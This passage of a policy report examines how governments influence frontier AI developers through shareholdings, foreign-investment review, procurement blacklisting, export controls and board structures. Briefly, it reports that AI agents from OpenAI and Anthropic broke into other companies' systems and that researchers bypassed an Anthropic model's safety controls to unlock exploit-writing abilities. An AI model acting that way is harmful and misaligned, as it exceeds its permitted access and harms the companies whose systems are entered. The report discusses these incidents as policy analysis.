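| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | January 2026 | About $230 billion |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion, early 2026 | About $230 billion |

Leading a round does not guarantee a board seat, and the funds' announcements mention none.

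The funds also have little voting power. Amazon and Google were to own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic between them after the IPO, in shares that generally have no vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). That leaves at most 71.6 per cent of the company in ordinary voting shares, which together have 49.9 per cent of the votes. If MGX owns 2 per cent of Anthropic in ordinary shares, it has about 1.4 per cent of the votes. The founders' company outvotes all these shareholders together, and an independent trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's filing. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation appoints the directors, and at SpaceX Musk has most of the votes.

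An investor's influence can depend little on its votes. Amazon and Google, for example, supply Anthropic with computing power, and about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through cloud marketplaces, chiefly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A sovereign fund that only owns shares has no comparable supply or sales channel to withhold.

### What US review lets a foreign fund receive

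The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. It once could review a deal only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law extended its reach to some smaller investments, and the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) implemented the change.

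The extension covers businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier developer very probably qualifies, if only because of the personal data it holds. The text of the rule on FindLaw brings a non-controlling investment under review if it gives the foreign investor any of these:

- access to important technical information that is not public
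- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- involvement in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

A passive foreign fund may therefore vote, collect dividends and read financial accounts. If it also receives model designs or training methods, or sends someone to board meetings, its investment falls under CFIUS's jurisdiction. This access is legal, but the committee can demand safeguards as a condition of approval, and the president can block or undo the deal.

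Whether a foreign investment is open to review depends more on the rights it carries than on its percentage. In one example in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, a foreign company buys 4 per cent of a technology business and may send an observer to its board. That investment is open to review, while a larger stake with only ordinary votes generally is not, unless it amounts to control.

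Most filings are voluntary, even for state funds. An investor must file because of its government links only if it acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent of the investor. Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand are exempt. MGX probably holds 1 or 2 per cent of Anthropic, far below the 25 per cent threshold.

A different rule can require a filing for even a very small stake if the investor gets one of the special rights and the business has critical technology that would need an export licence for the investor's country. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable model show how quickly this could become relevant. If a similar control classed a model as critical technology, a Gulf fund that then signed for an observer's seat would have to notify CFIUS at least 30 days before closing the deal. A fund that signed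 before the control took effect would not have to file, because the requirement generally depends on the date of the binding agreement, but CFIUS might still review the investment.

Foreign money can also enter through an American-managed fund. In one example in the federal regulations (eCFR), a foreign partner sits on such a fund's advisory board but controls no decisions and sees no technical secrets, and the partner's indirect stake falls outside review. MGX cannot use this exemption when it invests through a fund it manages itself.

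These rules rightly target the main risk of a foreign state shareholder, the leak of technical knowledge, but outsiders can't check how well they work. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the public doesn't know whether it examined MGX's purchases. The committee also answers to a president whose family has done business with MGX. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a dollar-linked token issued by World Liberty Financial, a company tied to the Trump family. The deal gives critics a fair reason to want more than a confidential review, though it doesn't prove that MGX received favourable treatment.

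### Anthropic's reasoning about Gulf money

Anthropic once treated Gulf governments differently as potential shareholders. When FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, while a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought the largest block.

A message from Dario Amodei to Anthropic's staff leaked in July 2025. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reported that Amodei wanted Gulf investment on a "purely financial" basis but saw a danger that the prospect of money in later rounds would give investors influence. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that Amodei accepted that the deals would enrich dictators. Amodei wrote that refusing any success that benefits bad people was "a pretty difficult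 principle to run a business on".

Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's next round within two months, and MGX co-led the one after that. In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a policy paper that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) called this a double standard because the policy paper does not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of the company.

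Biddle is right about the omission, because readers of a paper on authoritarian states and AI would want to know that one of those states owns part of Anthropic. But the paper is mainly about who leads in building and using AI, and a stake of 1 or 2 per cent gives Abu Dhabi a share of the profits rather than the models. The charge would be much stronger if Anthropic had softened its policies to please the fund, but Biddle's evidence covers only the stake and the failure to mention it.

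The influence that Amodei feared depends on how much a company needs a particular investor. Anthropic's May round drew dozens of investors, so the company could easily have replaced MGX's share of the money. Since its IPO, it can also sell shares to the public. OpenAI is more exposed to this influence. It loses far more money, MGX co-led its previous round, and in December it was struggling to fill its latest one.

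*Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Singapore's government had signed an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and model evaluation. GIC's large investment in Anthropic had not itself given Singapore such an agreement, though it may have helped the relationship. The investment can't have been necessary, because Anthropic has similar arrangements with testing institutes in the United States and Britain, whose governments own none of the company.

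### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known AI developer outside the United States and China. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round. President Macron has urged television viewers to download the company's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

The French state's financial role has nevertheless been small. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including the new money. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of Mistral and a seat on an advisory strategic committee. The other investors, including Bpifrance, contributed the remaining €400 million, so Bpifrance can have bought at most 3.4 per cent in that round. American venture capital firms had led the earlier rounds. Mistral's valuation, about $14 billion, was roughly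 an eightieth of Anthropic's in late November 2026, although the two figures are 14 months apart.

The French state matters more to Mistral as a customer than as an investor. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets all its services and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders and does not necessarily guarantee a large sum. Mistral also has large private customers, including ASML and the shipping group CMA CGM, which agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years.

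Computing power could tie Mistral more closely to the French state. Varghese reported that MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in France through a venture called Campus AI, with priority access for Mistral. The French state would then be a part-owner of Mistral, a customer and a supplier of its computing power. The project is meant to make France less dependent on American AI companies, but it would rely on capital from Abu Dhabi, which also owns shares in Mistral's American rivals, and presumably on chips from Nvidia, another American company.

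Mistral publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of many of its models. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without permission from Mistral or the French government. This spreads the benefit of France's support well beyond France. It also limits the control that any French government could gain by pressuring the company, at least over models already released.

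### Canada and South Korea

In December 2024, Canada promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments, for computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre that the American company CoreWeave would build and run. In August 2025, Cohere signed a non-binding agreement with the government to look for uses of AI in public services. The next month, the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada joined a $100 million addition to Cohere's funding at a valuation of about $7 billion, so it can have bought no more than 1.4 per cent of the company in that investment.

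The computing subsidy was worth more than the most the bank could have invested. As with Mistral, most of the government's support came in forms other than shareholding.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to compete in building their own large models. The programme offered about 530 billion won (some $380 million) of support in chips, data and help with hiring, and did not require shares in return. The teams were to aim for at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry planned to evaluate them roughly every six months and keep only two by 2027.

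In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used an image-processing component from a Chinese model, and the ministry decided that its entry wasn't independent enough. The decision shows how much power a state can have over a developer's technical choices without owning a share in it. Naver could carry on because it is a large company with its own income, but a start-up that lost its subsidised chips halfway through building a model would find it harder to continue.

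Supporting several teams protects the country from relying on one company. If the government had picked a single champion in 2025, it might have picked Naver. But the teams all have to please the same ministry, so they all have reason to avoid technical approaches that officials might reject.

### Investor, customer and computing supplier

A government's influence on a developer depends largely on what it can take away. An investor can sell its shares or stay out of the next funding round. A customer can cancel its orders. A computing supplier can slow the training of a new model or cut off service to existing users, which would hurt the developer far more quickly. A government that is investor, customer and supplier at once can use one threat to reinforce another.

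| State and developer | Shares | Customer | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Anthropic | GIC and Temasek | Safety agreement, no purchase announced in it | None reported |
| Abu Dhabi and OpenAI | MGX | Plan to offer ChatGPT nationwide | G42 is building a large site for OpenAI |
| Saudi Arabia and xAI | Humain, through SpaceX | Plan for Humain to use xAI's models across the kingdom | Planned 500-megawatt site |
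| France and Mistral | Bpifrance | Armed forces agreement | Planned Campus AI venture |
| Canada and Cohere | Business Development Bank | Non-binding agreement | Up to C$240 million |
| South Korea and its chosen teams | None required | Public use intended | Chips for selected teams |

Abu Dhabi's MGX is a minority investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Abu Dhabi is in a stronger position at OpenAI because G42 is also building the data centre campus in the Emirates where OpenAI plans to run a large cluster. Saudi Arabia plans a similar combination of investment and data centres with xAI. However, OpenAI and xAI have far more computing power in the United States and millions of customers outside the Gulf, so losing one Gulf partner would be expensive but would not put either out of business. The US government also decides whether the American chips for these sites can be exported.

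Mistral and Cohere are smaller, so a public contract or data centre of a given size matters more to them. Their other customers and private shareholders protect them. Mistral would be in real danger of depending on the French government if most of its revenue came from ministries and most of its computing power from a state-backed campus. So far, ASML's investment and the private contracts suggest that it is not becoming dependent.

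National champions have clearly increased the number of countries with a capable developer, but they have done less to spread frontier AI itself. The strongest public models in December 2026 come from American companies, and the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese. A model somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough for translating official documents or searching military files, and a government that can run one on its own machines is harder for a foreign supplier to pressure. Such a government would still need foreign developers for the most demanding work, such as finding weaknesses in well-defended software.

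Singapore's approach takes less political effort than building a national champion, and GIC has made a lot of money from it. But GIC's shares in Anthropic do not entitle Singapore to keep using the company's models. Singapore could lose access to the best of them if Washington again restricted the export of a model, as it did with Fable in June.

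## Government control without shares

The US government owns no part of Anthropic, yet in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Officials have several such powers over developers in which the state owns no shares. The table lists the main ones in the United States. Judges can review some of these powers far more closely than others.

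| Channel | Who decides | Legal basis | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement and blacklisting | Defence secretary | Two procurement security laws | Whether the decision fits the law, its procedures and the Constitution |
| Export controls | Commerce secretary | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Mainly whether the order exceeds the law or violates the Constitution |
| Emergency production | President, usually through agencies | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Whether the order fits the act and the Constitution |
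| Access before release | White House and the agencies it chooses | Executive order of June 2026 | Almost nothing, since developers take part voluntarily |
| Security clearances | The agency whose secrets are at stake | Executive orders | Constitutional claims, but rarely the judgement itself |
| Energy and data-centre permits | Mostly states and local councils | Land, energy and environmental laws | Whether officials followed the law and gave adequate reasons |

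### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have overridden both prohibitions.

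Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, describes a second source of tension. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the executive's questioning raised concern that the company might disable its software.

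On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and prohibited other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The subcontracting ban could hurt Anthropic much more than the lost contracts, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon. Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

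The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* added that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a supplier should not have "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic feared that the military would use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

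The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to buy from a supplier whose conditions it dislikes. Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, accepted this, according to DW. But disliking those conditions doesn't justify stopping other companies from dealing with the supplier. The department also weakened its claim of urgent danger by requiring Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

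Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. In an order quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), she wrote that the record suggested the stated reasons were "pretextual" and the real motive was unlawful retaliation. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. It judged the financial harm to one company less serious than judicial interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Anthropic therefore remained barred from Pentagon work despite Lin's order in California.

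Other officials still wanted the company's technology. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sold chip-making equipment to China. This one required a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Wilfully breaching export law is a crime,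 so the company had good reason to comply at once.

The letter followed a report that researchers had bypassed the safety controls of an Anthropic model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the method reportedly unlocked the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other developers' models. If that was right, the government should have explained why it restricted only Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that officials singled the company out because of the Pentagon dispute. Outsiders could not judge whether this was true because the department had not published the order or its reasons.

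Mayer Brown, a law firm, found the legal basis doubtful for three reasons. First, export rules had previously covered a model's weights or source code, but never the model itself. Second, the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology, and a bill before Congress would give it the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed it already had. Third, the letter applied to Canadians as well as Russians, although one of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason for concern.

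Few people had to agree before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. After the letter, the national cyber director, the head of Commerce's AI testing centre and Kessler met senior Anthropic officials, according to Semafor. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

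An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued to overturn the order. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Courts also tend to dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the disputed order. A department can therefore shut down a product for a few weeks and obtain changes from the developer without having to defend its legal theory in court.

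### Two rulings on the blacklisting

On 27 August Lin issued a final ruling for Anthropic and set aside the designation before her. The law at issue concerns sabotage by an adversary. In March she had rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could label an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026).

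The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law applies to a supplier's actions, whatever its motives. Anthropic denied that it had a remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. They agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

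Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and so requires deliberate subversion, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that any developer that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her warning is persuasive because every frontier developer trains limits into its models and could change them in the next version. On the majority's reading, the secretary could find a supply chain risk at any of these developers and would need to act only against those that refused his terms.

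On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Anthropic can still sell to everyone else.

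### Emergency production powers

During the February dispute, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms, according to an Atlantic article summarised by Claw Times. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to influence domestic industry in the interests of "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Under the act's best-known power, the government can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders.

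That power suits standard goods such as steel or vaccines, but it is less clear that it could have given Hegseth what he wanted. The act's regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore its limits would be a new product. The government would have replied that it wanted the same software without a private company's conditions. No court has decided the point, because Hegseth chose the blacklist instead.

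The government can also use the act to collect information. In a 2023 order, President Biden invoked it to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

Congress must renew most of the Defense Production Act every few years. Its 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so any new order would need a later extension. A president's power over industry is also limited in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

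### Access to models before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump called off its signing on 21 May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks phoned to object. On 5 June Trump signed a directive on getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence staff. His order of 29 September only changed the government's name for AI.

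Testing began before the June order. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Semafor reported that officials later told Commerce's testing centre to stop similar work while they put the order into effect, so even deciding which agency should see the models caused friction within the government.

Early access lets officials see what a model can do while they can still ask for changes. Trump's order does not let them block a release, but ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop one by other means. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners. Axios' sources had said in May that the companies were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps".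 If a developer delays a model because it fears an order, it has no order to challenge in court.

### The September accord and its deadlines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The companies met at the White House after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

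The accord's four layers are technical and organisational controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Amodei called the document "a start", and Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported.

A government task force oversees the follow-up. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and one of its aims is to prevent excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed the first dates:

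- By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same.
- Also by 31 December, the companies are to publish a roadmap of technical controls for cybersecurity, biosecurity and other areas.
- By the end of January 2027, they must set minimum standards for their internal controls.

The second and third of these come from *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set a January date for board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

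The accord gives the government much less control than the June letter did. Companies hire their own auditors, and the published terms give officials no power to stop a model that fails an audit. The accord may still create obligations indirectly. A listed company could be sued for falsely telling investors that it has met the accord's standards. Congress could also easily copy an agreed minimum standard into law.

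### Clearances and permits

A developer doing classified work needs security clearances for its facilities and for individual employees. The Pentagon decides most contractors' facility clearances and looks closely at foreign owners. A company must report any foreign holding of 5 per cent or more in a class of its shares, well above the 1 or 2 per cent of Anthropic that Abu Dhabi's MGX probably owns.

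Judges are more reluctant to intervene in decisions about security clearances than in procurement. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that courts should not ordinarily second-guess an agency's decision to deny a clearance, although people can still bring constitutional claims. In 2025 federal judges struck down orders that had suspended the clearances of lawyers at firms Trump disliked, and the government appealed. The power to deny or suspend clearances gives officials a great deal of control over a developer that depends on intelligence work, but little over one that sells mostly to the public.

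Permits affect every developer because data centres can't run without electricity, but the federal government controls only part of the process. Local councils decide on land use, and state regulators handle most air permits and local electricity supply. Federal agencies matter most for interstate power lines, nuclear plants and federal land. A July 2025 executive order directed them to offer federal land for data centres. So far the federal government has used its influence mainly to speed up construction, and Trump repeated his support for rapid expansion at the September meeting despite local opposition.

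Officials could use the same influence selectively. An official who wanted to punish a developer could process a rival's permit application first, without refusing the developer's own. The developer could sue over an unreasonable delay, but the case might take longer than the delay. No public evidence shows that the administration has treated a frontier developer this way.

### Soft nationalisation

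*Soft Nationalization*, published by the think tank Convergence Analysis in 2024, used its title as the name for a gradual increase in government control over frontier developers through successive policy measures of this kind. It predicted that national security concerns would drive the process, that the line between regulation and nationalisation would blur, and that the US government would take full ownership only as a last resort. It considered a takeover modelled on the Manhattan Project unrealistic, partly because private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry. It presented this as a forecast and did not recommend it.

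Much of the forecast matches what happened in 2026. Officials used procurement law, export law and requests for early access, mostly citing security, and did not take over any developer. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory measures blurred in June, when a voluntary review and a compulsory licence appeared within ten days of each other. The Cairo Review concluded that the United States was already on the path to soft nationalisation.

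The idea that government control has steadily increased fits the record less well. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement, the review period shrank from 90 days to 30, the export controls lasted 18 days, and a judge annulled one of the two Pentagon designations. The legal precedents have outlasted these measures. The Commerce Department has claimed that access to a model can count as an export, and an appeals court has approved a very broad definition of supply chain risk. A later administration could use both without a new law.

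*Soft Nationalization* also says little about officials who use security powers for other purposes. Lin's finding of probable retaliation is the clearest sign of this danger in 2026, although the D.C. Circuit saw no such motive in the case before it. Even a government with no plan to control the industry could misuse these powers against individual companies.

### What shares would add

Convergence Analysis researchers note in a comment that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. A government can also gain control without owning shares, as the June letter gave the Commerce Department more immediate control over Anthropic's products than any minority stake would have.

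A government that tests models before release already knows more about their abilities than an ordinary shareholder does. Shares with information rights would also let it see more of the developer's spending, plans and board decisions. It would gain more information this way at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which must now publish its accounts.

The power to appoint directors mostly depends on ownership or a special agreement. In one exception, the Pentagon can require contractors under foreign control to have directors it approves as a condition of a security clearance. A president can also press for a change of leadership without a formal right. Before the government owned any Intel shares, Trump called on the company's chief executive to resign, but the executive kept his job. With enough shareholder votes, the government could have tried to replace the board.

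A state without shares in an AI developer has only a weak financial motive, chiefly tax revenue, to avoid restricting it. A state shareholder loses money when it restricts the company, so ownership might make officials slower to use their other powers, whether their reasons for using them are good or bad.

Finally, shares give the state more lasting control than measures an official can withdraw. Lutnick ended the export controls with one decision, and a new defence secretary could drop the blacklisting just as quickly. The state keeps its shares until it sells them, so a later government inherits the votes along with the value. The laws behind the other powers also last, but each administration must choose to use them and may have to defend that choice in court.

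State ownership would also hurt a developer abroad. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that foreigners would distrust an American developer partly owned by its government, much as the United States distrusts the Chinese company Huawei. Some of that distrust already exists. Simon Koser, co-founder of the start-up Tzafon, told Buntz that the growing focus on national security might by itself lead European companies and governments to prefer a European supplier such as Mistral. A week later, the June letter gave them a practical reason to do so.

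The government's existing powers could also help it acquire shares. Semafor's reporter suggested that the controls on Anthropic might be a step towards public ownership. There is no evidence that Lutnick asked Anthropic for shares in return for lifting the controls, but a company whose best products depend on one official's permission would find such a request very hard to refuse.

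## What a state shareholder can change inside an AI company

A government that held 5 per cent of the shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX could not elect a director on its own. A foundation chooses OpenAI's board, a trust and the founders choose Anthropic's, and Elon Musk's votes decide SpaceX's board elections. A state shareholder's influence over decisions such as releasing a new model therefore depends on the special rights it negotiates and its other powers over the company.

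### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. OpenAI says the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in an October 2025 restructuring. The restructuring left the foundation with 26 per cent of the shares and a warrant for more if the company reaches a set valuation, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Decoder reported that Microsoft held slightly more, about 27 per cent. If neither has bought shares since, the March 2026 round will dilute them to roughly 22 and 23 per cent.

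Microsoft's larger stake doesn't let it choose directors. Only the foundation's board can appoint them, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows the restructuring. The foundation can also dismiss directors, though it shares that power with others. A government with 5 per cent would be in the same position as Microsoft, but with a fifth as many shares.

The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model. This power comes from OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose consent it needed for the restructuring. The agreement requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Nearly all the foundation's other directors served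 on both boards at the time of the restructuring, which made the foundation less independent than its powers suggest.

Two state governments that own no OpenAI shares thus obtained more say over its governance structure than a 5 per cent stake would give Washington. Their agreement may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if that structure got in the way of an IPO at a good price. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its registration statement confidentially, so investors can't yet check the current terms in a prospectus.

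### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes who holds each class.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of most votes, shared among all holders |
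| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | One share, held by the founders' company | No | 50.1% of most votes |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Staff other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees who, according to Anthropic, are to have no financial interest in the company. Four seats were filled in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a health charity, and the others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design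 the trust, describes it as a response to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful.

Before the IPO, the trust chose four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), it can also block important decisions, but under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the company's charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That notice would give the trust's directors time to object.

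Outsiders know less about who could remove the trust. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end it. loops found no such rule in the September charter and concluded it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and staff together can overrule the trust. If so, they would make the final decision, and a government that bought shares on the exchange would have no vote in it.

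The founders' company elects the directors the trust does not choose. Its single share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so no new shareholder can replace all its members in one year.

OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5 per cent stake. Anthropic has given the same fraction of itself to its own Public Benefit Fund, which can donate to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $69 billion at the closing price on 24 November, but it has no votes with which to pressure the founders.

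### SpaceX and Musk

Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and no trust or foundation shares that control. According to investingLive's (2026) summary of the company's May filing, ordinary Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Musk held 12.3 per cent of Class A shares and 93.6 per cent of Class B shares, which gave him 85.1 per cent of all votes. According to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), he was to have more than 82 per cent of the votes at the June listing and serve as chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman.

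Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Elon Musk from SpaceX's board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, so a government could not remove him with Class A shares, however many it held. Fortune (2026) reported that fund overseers objected to this rule in a letter, pointing out that Musk would have to vote against himself. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, quoted in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, called the rule "not common", because boards normally keep the power to dismiss a chief executive.

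### The vote count

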